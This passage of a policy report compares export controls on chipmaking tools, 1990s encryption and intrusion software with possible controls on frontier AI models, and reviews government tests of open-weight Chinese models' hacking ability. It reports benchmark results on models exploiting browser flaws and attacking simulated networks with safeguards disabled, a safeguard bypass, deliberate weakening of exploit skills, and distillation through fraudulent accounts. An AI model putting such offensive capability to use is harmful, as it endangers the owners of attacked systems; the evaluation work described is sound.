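The foreign direct product rule is the harsher measure. On 2 December 2024, BIS expanded it to cover more chipmaking tools going to China, including foreign tools that contain a chip made with American technology, as almost all modern tools do.

BIS exempted 33 countries from the new rules, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exemption left most decisions about Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to China with their own governments. France was also exempt, although it makes few of these machines, so the list reflected general trust as well as matching controls.

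Dutch and Japanese officials knew throughout the negotiations that Washington could use this rule, which must have made them more willing to agree. The exemption was their countries' reward for agreeing, but BIS could remove it whenever it decided they had not done enough.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a law that would require the administration to act on this threat. As first introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give officials 150 days to persuade allied countries that make chipmaking tools to match US controls. If any ally refused, the administration would have to extend US jurisdiction to that country's exports.

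The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, however precise. It also requires a licence to service equipment in the targeted Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing applications. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Factories in China that foreign companies already own are exempt. Once an ally adopts the controls, officials may lift the American ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own.

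The House Foreign Affairs Committee considered a milder text on 22 April. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days and replaces outright refusal of licences for the targeted factories with a presumption of refusal. But it lists "removing existing license exemptions" for allied countries among the tools officials could use, which would put the December 2024 exemption at risk. The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, reported that senators had put a stronger version into their draft of the annual defence bill.

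The choice of a defence bill matters because Congress passes one every year. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a bill text of more than 4,000 pages that includes three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). One of them is the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The House could vote on the bill within days.

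One of the sponsors' main arguments is fairness. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complained that US limits are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". He has a point, since American engineers aren't allowed to repair machines in advanced Chinese factories, but their Japanese competitors are. If three years of negotiation haven't closed that gap, perhaps only a deadline will.

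The Dutch government argues that the deadline would damage the cooperation it is meant to produce. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said in June that export control "simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

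France has sided with the Netherlands. Its junior trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all the EU's instruments "remain available" if the Match Act passes, but that France would not react impulsively, according to ANP's *Frankrijk deelt Nederlandse zorgen over de Match Act* (2026). Those instruments presumably include the EU's 2023 anti-coercion law, which lets the EU restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on a member state.

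ASML also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, becoming its largest shareholder at the time. Both companies are founders of the Tech Creators Coalition, which aims to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). A French minister who defends ASML's right to follow only European export law would find it hard to tell Mistral to follow US export law.

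ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* compares the act to a similar US attempt in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is different because negotiations have gone on for years and the allies would lose sales rather than energy they considered vital. The allies also still need American parts, so ASML could hardly ignore Washington for long.

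### Sales rose after the controls

The controls did not reduce China's spending on foreign tools at first. ASML's annual reports show the opposite:

| Year | ASML revenue from China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

NL Times puts the total for the latest three years at €27 billion, which leaves about €9.5 billion for 2025. Japan's sales followed a similar pattern. In the first quarter of 2024, its exports of chipmaking equipment to China were 82% higher than a year earlier, and China took at least half of Japan's exports of this equipment for the third quarter in a row.

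Some of this was stockpiling. Chinese buyers had more than nine months between the American rules and the Japanese ones, and nearly eleven before the Dutch ones. The Dutch government then licensed ASML to keep shipping restricted machines until the end of 2023, though it revoked part of a licence shortly before the year ended, which stopped a few deliveries. That December, Chinese imports of Dutch lithography equipment reached $1.1 billion, about eleven times the figure a year earlier.

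But stockpiling isn't the only explanation. ASML said it had met less than half of Chinese demand in the previous two years and was filling old orders while customers elsewhere delayed theirs. Most of the machines were of types the allies still allowed, and many went to factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. American toolmakers also sold more to China in this period. The totals therefore don't show how much of this equipment the controls were meant to stop.

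The controls are better judged by what Chinese factories could make. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made using DUV machines. SMIC could not buy an EUV machine, which would have made such chips cheaper to produce and easier to improve. In December 2025 press reports said that a prototype EUV machine had been built in Shenzhen with help from former ASML engineers, but had not yet made a working chip. The controls seem to have worked much better on ASML's EUV machines, which were never shipped to China, than on DUV machines, which Chinese factories had been buying for years.

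Lutnick has questioned even the first of those results. According to NL Times, he said in June 2026 that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it.

### Servicing the machines already there

ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, and that the Dutch and Japanese governments still allow this even for types of machine the companies may no longer sell there. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

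If they are right, a ban on servicing would undo much of the benefit of stockpiling. For example, a factory that needs ten new machines a year and buys thirty in the year before a control has a two-year surplus, as long as somebody keeps the machines running. If the machines fail after a year without the maker's help, most of the surplus is useless.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop so quickly. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and were hired locally, and they could do the same job for a new employer. Chinese companies already make some spare parts, including light sources, and unauthorised suppliers sell others. Lithography would be the hardest to keep going. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that limiting sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. The warning serves ASML's interests, but it is plausible, especially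 for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already close to the best.

### How models differ

| | Advanced chipmaking tools | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One for EUV, a handful for most of the rest | Several American and Chinese labs, and Mistral |
| Form | A machine, up to about 180 tonnes for EUV | A file or an online service |
| American parts | In the machine itself | In the chips that train and run the model |
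| Copying | Takes years, even with former employees | Hours for an open file, longer by distillation |
| After delivery | Needs parts and engineers | Weights keep working, but hosted access needs the developer |
| Lost sales | Toolmakers in all three countries | Depends on whether the control covers named customers or publication |

A control's effect probably depends most on the number of suppliers. When the Netherlands refused to license EUV machines, Chinese customers had no other supplier, so one country's decision had a large effect. Mistral competes with free Chinese models, so a French control would have a similar effect only if Mistral's model had an ability that those models lacked.

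Governments also had more time to act because chipmaking machines are physical goods. Customs officers can inspect them, and chipmakers can't stockpile more of them than ASML can build. The Dutch government published its rule two months before it took effect. If France gave the same notice of a control on publishing weights, Mistral could release its model before the control began, and anyone who wanted a copy could download it. At one byte per weight, Mistral Large 4 would take up roughly a terabyte, which someone could download in a little over two hours on an ordinary one-gigabit office connection.

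ASML and Mistral both rely on American technology, but this gives Washington less control over AI models than over chipmaking equipment. ASML needs American components for every new machine, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so a US ban could stop the next delivery. A ban on chips could delay Mistral's next model, but customers could keep running the previous one. Chatham House adds that labs can get around limits on hardware by making their algorithms more efficient, as DeepSeek did.

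The United States also depends on ASML. American chip companies rely on factories that use ASML machines, so the US government would hurt its own industry if it cut ASML off. This gave the Dutch government some bargaining power. The United States doesn't depend on Mistral for anything comparable, so it could act against the company with little harm to itself, although it would also gain little.

Finally, controls on tools left the toolmakers with a large market. ASML gave up selling its newest machines in China and still more than tripled its revenue there by selling older ones. American companies had also given up sales, which supported Washington's appeal to fairness. That appeal would be weaker in AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their services out of China by choice and a formal restriction would cost them little extra. Losing a few Chinese customers for a closed model might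 not cost Mistral much either, but a control on publishing weights would cost it more.

### What could carry over to Mistral

The Dutch approach of using national law would suit France well. France could adopt its own control on closed weights, justify it on its own security grounds, and avoid naming China or the United States. In return, the United States could promise not to apply its foreign direct product rule to French models, as it did for Dutch and Japanese tools. If the January 2025 rule had included such an exemption, a Paris lab would not have needed BIS's permission to sell weights in Poland.

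License Exception IEC would be an even better template, because it already gives countries easier access to US items if they adopt equivalent controls. For AI, those countries could use restricted American models without individual licences, which would benefit many more French voters than easier imports of quantum parts. BIS could judge controls on each kind of model separately, as it does for the items in its IEC table, but it would have to define equivalence by what a model can do.

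The rule on servicing chipmaking equipment has a partial equivalent for AI models. When Mistral installs a closed model on a customer's own computers, it usually also provides updates and technical help, and a licence could cover both. A government has more control over hosted access than over any lithography machine, because the developer can end that access in minutes. But a servicing rule would have little effect on open models, because customers can get help from any competent engineer.

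The Netherlands and Japan took most of a year to follow the United States in 2023, and the Dutch took almost another year to adopt the October 2023 restriction as their own. France could not copy that timetable, because a leading AI model can be out of date by then. The governments would have to agree on the type of control before the model existed and leave only the decision on a particular model for later. The case of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines is encouraging, because they were already listed for export control when Washington raised its objection.

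Chatham House argues that allies need a consistent position from Washington to follow, but US chip policy has been inconsistent. Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips that earlier rules would have blocked, while Congress wants the Dutch to stop servicing old machines. The Netherlands got its exemption in December 2024 and two years later was fighting a bill that could remove it. If France were offered the same kind of exemption for Mistral, its negotiators would want to know how long it would last, and should probably ask for the French control to end automatically if Washington withdrew the exemption.

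## Encryption and intrusion software: earlier attempts to control code among allies

Western governments have twice tried to control software the way they control machines. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and pressed its allies to do the same, but it had given up most of its own controls by the end of 2000. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control tools for breaking into computers, but the United States took more than eight years to apply that control. Both kinds of software are closer to AI models than ASML's machines are, because anyone with a copy can make another.

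### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, almost all its customers were armies and spies, and the US government treated encryption products as munitions. The State Department licensed each sale on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that an exporter had to name the final customer and might wait months for an answer. The law made no exception for products the customer could get elsewhere.

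By the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption too, and a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version of a product at home and a weak one overseas was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies sold the weak version to everyone. A control aimed at foreigners thus reduced security inside the United States, much as Anthropic's American customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

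US export controls on encryption depended on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in a month or so, but would have needed over 5,000 years for 56 bits. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built computer that cost less than $250,000. The government lifted the controls on 56-bit products two months later.

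| Date | What US companies could export with little or no licensing |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with 40-bit keys and approved algorithms |
| 1997 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length, after a technical review, to most non-government customers |
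| October 2000 | Keys of any length to any customer in the EU and eight other countries, on notifying the government |

Key length measures the strength of a well-designed cipher, yet the key-length limits went out of date in a few years. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that training compute, by contrast, does not reliably measure what a model can do.

The weak products also remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted "export-grade" keys from the 1990s, and that an attacker could use them to break connections that looked secure.

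### Free software, foreign products and the courts

In 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government didn't challenge the book, but maintained that exporting the same code on a disk required a licence.

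Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The German economics ministry helped fund GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP. In October 2000, the US government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

President Clinton declared in a 1996 executive order that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). Officials could consider those products but did not have to. Clinton also declared that the facts about their availability were too secret for a court to examine.

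This made some sense, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the NSA gained from weak defaults even if a careful spy could download PGP. The reasoning applies poorly to AI. The main fear about a model like Mythos 5 is what a few determined attackers might do with it, and they are the people most likely to make the effort to find a substitute.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had been a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program online without a licence and argued that the First Amendment protected it as speech. He won in the district court and again before three appeal judges in 1999. The appeal court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the panel sat. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger,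 another appeal court held that source code is protected speech, but it didn't strike down the controls. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

### How the allies broke ranks

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which dissolved in 1994. Its 17 members kept common lists of goods to deny to the Soviet bloc and China, and could block one another's sales, but they disagreed about encryption. *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops 2005) records that in 1991 COCOM lifted controls on encryption software that was on general sale or in the public domain, while the United States kept its own stricter rules.

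The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and kept the exemption. Australia, France, New Zealand, Russia and the United States still controlled the exempted software. France was the United States' natural partner on encryption at the time because it also had strict domestic rules.

In December 1998 the Clinton administration got most of what it wanted from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members dropped controls on keys of up to 56 bits but limited the exemption for mass-market products to 64 bits. Public-domain software stayed exempt. A company in a country previously without controls would, in principle, need a licence to export ordinary software with the 128-bit keys that customers had come to expect.

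The agreement lasted two years. Reports for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States, Britain and their closest partners used to intercept commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying for business advantage. Diffie and Landau say this united countries as different as Denmark, which had no controls, and France. The French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, had already announced in January 1999 that people in France could use 128-bit keys. In June 2000 EU ministers agreed to end most encryption licensing within the EU and for close trading partners. Washington announced matching changes on 17 July, and in December Wassenaar removed the 64-bit limit.

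The Bureau of Export Administration wrote that other members "continue to track the U.S. position", but by its own account of the October 2000 rules, the United States was adjusting to the EU. Allied disagreement explains only part of the retreat. Vice President Gore had announced the main relaxation in September 1999, nine months before the EU acted, when a bill to force the change had already passed five House committees. American industry and Congress brought about this first step, and the Europeans then forced the United States to relax its controls further.

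EPIC, a privacy group, noted that the January 2000 rules weakened supporters of strict controls in other countries. Once one large supplier had loosened its rules, officials elsewhere found it harder to defend theirs.

The United States kept some controls. Companies still had to submit many products for review, and they needed licences for some sales to foreign governments, for sales to embargoed countries and for sales of tools that break encryption. In the 2000 financial year officials handled 1,094 licence applications and refused nine. By then the system mostly gave the government information about what companies were selling and to whom, which an intelligence agency would still find useful.

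### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Wassenaar members added two kinds of surveillance tool to their export control list in December 2013. Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018) traces the change to proposals by France and Britain, after campaigners warned that repressive governments were using such tools against dissidents and reporters. Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016) names some European examples, sold by Germany's FinFisher and France's Vupen. If Britain or France had restricted the tools alone, customers would probably have turned to suppliers in other countries, so both governments had reason to want a common control.

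One entry covered systems that monitor a whole country's internet traffic. It applied only to products that met every condition on a list, including extracting the content of messages, searching it by name or address, and mapping who knows whom. Few companies complained about this entry.

The other control was much broader. It defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that outside instructions can run. Governments controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate this software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself. The aim was to restrict spyware sellers' equipment while still letting researchers exchange samples of malicious code.

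The clause about the execution path failed to distinguish attacks from defensive software. A program normally runs its instructions in the order its programmers set, and an attacker diverts it to other instructions. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, point out that defenders do this too. Microsoft's Detours library diverts a program so that engineers can repair it while it runs. BlackICE, an early Windows firewall, installed itself by changing how Windows ran.

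A lawyer could argue that the first half of the definition excludes both products, because neither hides from monitoring or defeats protections. A researcher who has found a flaw in a browser can't make that argument. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a demonstration that gets past the browser's protections and runs her own code, which meets both halves of the definition. She can send the demonstration abroad, but a tool that generates such demonstrations automatically is controlled. Her unpublished explanation of how to write such a demonstration was also controlled, even if she was sending it to the company that could fix the browser.

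### One text, two applications

The EU added the entries to its common list at the end of 2014 with little protest. The US government published its draft in May 2015 and met strong opposition.

The draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. BIS wrote that the controls covered products for testing a network by attacking it and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. By default, it would refuse licences for anything that could exploit a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company might need tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover emails, bug reports and conversations between its engineers in different countries.

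Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) disagreed, arguing that the controls did not restrict researching or selling exploits. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to curb commercial surveillance systems. They were probably right about the intention, but an exporter facing criminal penalties has to go by the text. EFF noted that Britain's version did not restrict vulnerability reporting, so part of the trouble came from how the American draft implemented Wassenaar.

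BIS withdrew the draft after receiving almost 300 comments, and the United States asked the other members to reopen the text. They rejected most of its proposals in 2016 but accepted three changes in December 2017:

- The entries now cover products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than the original "operation" or "communication".
- Know-how is exempt when people exchange it to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
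- Products that only deliver basic software updates are exempt.

The BIS rule of October 2021, which took effect in early 2022, added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. It lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without a licence. They generally still need one for governments on several US lists of restricted countries, and for most private customers in countries such as China and Russia, though banks, insurers and hospitals there can still get intrusion-testing tools. The exception never applies if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. BIS expected only 170 extra licence applications a year, far fewer than the tens of thousands Google had warned of, and put the paperwork cost at $2,520, excluding legal fees.

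The fix was mostly to ask who would use a tool and whether they had permission. Bratus (2015) had argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that judging software by its technical features alone does not work, because attackers and defenders need the same features.

European governments differed in how strictly they applied the entries. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it a year later. In 2023 German prosecutors charged former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Pegasus, the best-known spyware of the period, came from Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member and whose government licensed the sales itself.

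### What Wassenaar can and cannot require

Any Wassenaar member can propose a new entry, but all 42 must accept it, usually at a meeting each December. Each government then writes the entry into its own law. The arrangement is not a binding treaty and has no power to punish a member that delays, so the United States faced no penalty for its eight-year delay.

Each Wassenaar member also decides for itself whether to approve individual sales. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that members, unlike those of COCOM, cannot veto one another's exports. Members tell one another about some refusals, but a government may approve a sale that another has refused. If Wassenaar listed AI models, France could still license Mistral to sell one to a customer the United States would refuse.

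Russia has been a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement from the start because the founders wanted to include former opponents. Ruohonen and Kimppa observed that it remained a member alongside Ukraine even after annexing Crimea in 2014. Since 2022, Russian vetoes have largely blocked changes to the control list, and the arrangement has no established procedure for expelling a member.

The deadlock also makes mistakes harder to correct. In 2017, the United States needed the consent of every member, including Russia, to correct the intrusion-software text. A first attempt at defining a dangerous AI model would very likely need similar corrections.

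Like-minded governments have therefore begun to agree on control-list entries among themselves and put them into national law. Between 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States all adopted controls on quantum computers that start at 34 qubits, a threshold they almost certainly coordinated. The EU's 2025 list and the American licence exception for allies with matching controls followed the same approach.

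These plurilateral controls avoid the deadlock, but each government can still decide whether to grant a licence and can drop the control later. They also do not bind China, which has never been a Wassenaar member.

### Where the comparison with AI models holds

A competent programmer can write a strong encryption program from a published description of a few pages. A paper can explain how a lab trained a frontier model, but a rival still needs the data, the chips and months of work to reproduce it. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a customer at any time, which no seller of encryption software could do.

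Foreign encryption products were also often as strong as American ones. In AI there is still a gap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American government tests from July 2026 in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release, failed to gain full control in any of 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, averaged 20. A control on those models therefore withheld a real capability at that date, whereas by 1999 the encryption controls withheld very little from anyone looking for strong encryption.

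Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these advantages disappear and the file spreads as PGP did. But unlike PGP, which ran on any home computer, a large model needs expensive hardware, so controls on chips can still limit its use.

A US control on publishing weights might do better in court than the encryption controls did. The judges in Bernstein relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and they left open whether the same applied to code that only machines read. Hardly anyone reads model weights the way programmers read source code. A research paper about the training method would have much stronger protection. A French court would apply French and European guarantees of free expression and research instead of US precedent.

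The intrusion-software case suggests that a broad definition could also restrict defensive tools. A rule covering models that "can find and exploit software flaws" would apply to Mythos 5, but also to models that a hospital's security team would want to use. For closed models, governments could borrow from the 2021 rule and set conditions on the customer and the permitted use, while exempting work to report and repair flaws. Mistral could apply such conditions to the less restricted version of Large 4 that it gives to vetted partners, but not to the version that anyone can download.

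## Chinese open-weight models: what allied agreement cannot withhold

Even if every allied government matched a US restriction on models like Claude Mythos 5, and every American and allied lab obeyed, anyone with enough computing power could still download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks. No downloadable model came close in June, when the US government cut foreigners off from Mythos 5. Allied countries can therefore still withhold the newest abilities, but probably only for some months.

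### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Mistral Large 4. For the first few days, customers could use it only on Moonshot's servers. During that time, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

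ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model earns credit in stages, from crashing the faulty code to running any code on the target, which in effect gives the attacker control of the target.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete on its own 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

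| | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited completely | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |

The 76% figure comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, had scored 24% and reached step 11 on average.

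Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a weakly defended network once given access, but it could not build a complete browser attack. It would therefore have been more useful to a criminal with a stolen password than to one who still needed a way in.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published before these tests, argued that the June order was hard to sustain because comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That was true of the bypass Amazon had reported, but not of everything Mythos 5 could do.

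The two institutes called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking skill is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary customer would have gotten refusals from the American models, so the gap for that customer was smaller than the one in the table.

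Moonshot then released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. Few people can run such a large model at home. Mistral's compressed Large 4 fits on four Nvidia B200 chips, and at the same ratio Kimi K3 would need about eleven.

### How far behind the best open model is

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had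 fewer of them.

GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, it cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

AISI repeated the comparison in December with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with more training, and found that the gap was about the same. AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's new, better-secured networks. Mythos 5 was five months old when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

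Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Differences this small could easily be luck, so they don't show that Kimi is better. Neither model got through the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

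Kimi may still be weaker at writing working exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured this ability and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. AISI's networks mostly test whether a model can complete a long attack, so Kimi's match with Mythos 5 may not extend to finding and exploiting new flaws, which is what made the Mythos models worth restricting. It is unclear how hard it would be for someone with the weights to train the exploit-writing ability back in.

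Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the best open-weight model for general work. Moonshot's release of the model, in which no allied government had a say, raised the best open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis index from 32 to 46. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, so the largest lead that allies could withhold on that index, even with perfect cooperation, fell from 26 points to 12.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open ones in 2027, Martin reports.

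### Do erratic US controls send buyers to China?

Many critics of the June order say it helped the companies it was meant to hold back. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown boosted Chinese developers, whose models are close in ability and much cheaper. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, another Washington think tank, put the same warning in the title of its analysis, *Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, who draw on that analysis, President Macron said European governments could not build on models that Washington might turn off overnight. A Chinese model need not be the best to benefit from such worries. It only has to be useful, available and widely adopted, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

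Chinese labs saw an opportunity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that companies anywhere could download it. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, say that the timing was no coincidence. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train, so the order can only have influenced when it was released and how it was advertised.

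OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models with one account. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that its four most-used models the previous week were all Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of usage among the site's top models in 2026, up from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024.

However, Commerce sent its order on the Friday evening of the week that Fortune describes, so nearly all of that usage came before anyone had lost access. Price is the obvious explanation instead. CEPA reports that American and European startups are moving to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi K3, and that Kimi K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

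OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. They can switch models in minutes, while a large bank tends to buy from an AI company or cloud provider under a contract. The site counts tokens, so a cheap model doing a lot of routine work can outrank an expensive one that earns far more. But it leaves out models that people run on their own machines, which probably makes Chinese models look less popular than they are. Isolating the effect of the order would require following the same customers from before June to after it and allowing for the arrival of Kimi K3 in July. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

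The diversion argument is more convincing for governments, which care more than startups do about whether a supplier will still be available next year. But some of the best-known examples predate the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and Singapore's national model, both built on Qwen, but their developers had already chosen Qwen in 2025. The order probably gave buyers one more reason to choose Chinese models, which they were already doing.

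### What a few months are worth

AISI sees the time before attackers get a model equivalent to the best closed ones as a chance for defenders to use those closed models to find and repair flaws. The repairs remain in place afterwards, so restrictions can do lasting good even if attackers will have the same abilities within half a year.

A delay helps defenders only if they have access to frontier models. Suppose defenders in the United States and allied countries together repair 100 serious flaws a month, and an open model catches up after five months. They will have repaired 500 flaws by then, or 600 if a control delays the open model by a month. But if the control also cuts off the allied defenders, who were doing 40% of the work, the total after six months is 360, fewer than with no control. These figures are invented, but the June order did cut off Anthropic's foreign partners.

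Controls on closed American models can delay Chinese models mainly by making distillation harder. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Identity checks by resellers in allied countries would help prevent this.

Some people think a lead of months could matter far more than this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls believe that the first country whose models can build their own successors might gain a decisive lead. They add that slowing down for safety would be too risky for the United States unless China slowed down too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others see self-improvement as an ordinary step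 in AI development, and expect tighter controls to make China self-reliant sooner. Rhodium thinks that models can't yet build their successors without people but may be getting close. The case for protecting a lead in hacking is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on who is right about self-improvement.

### What allies could still do together

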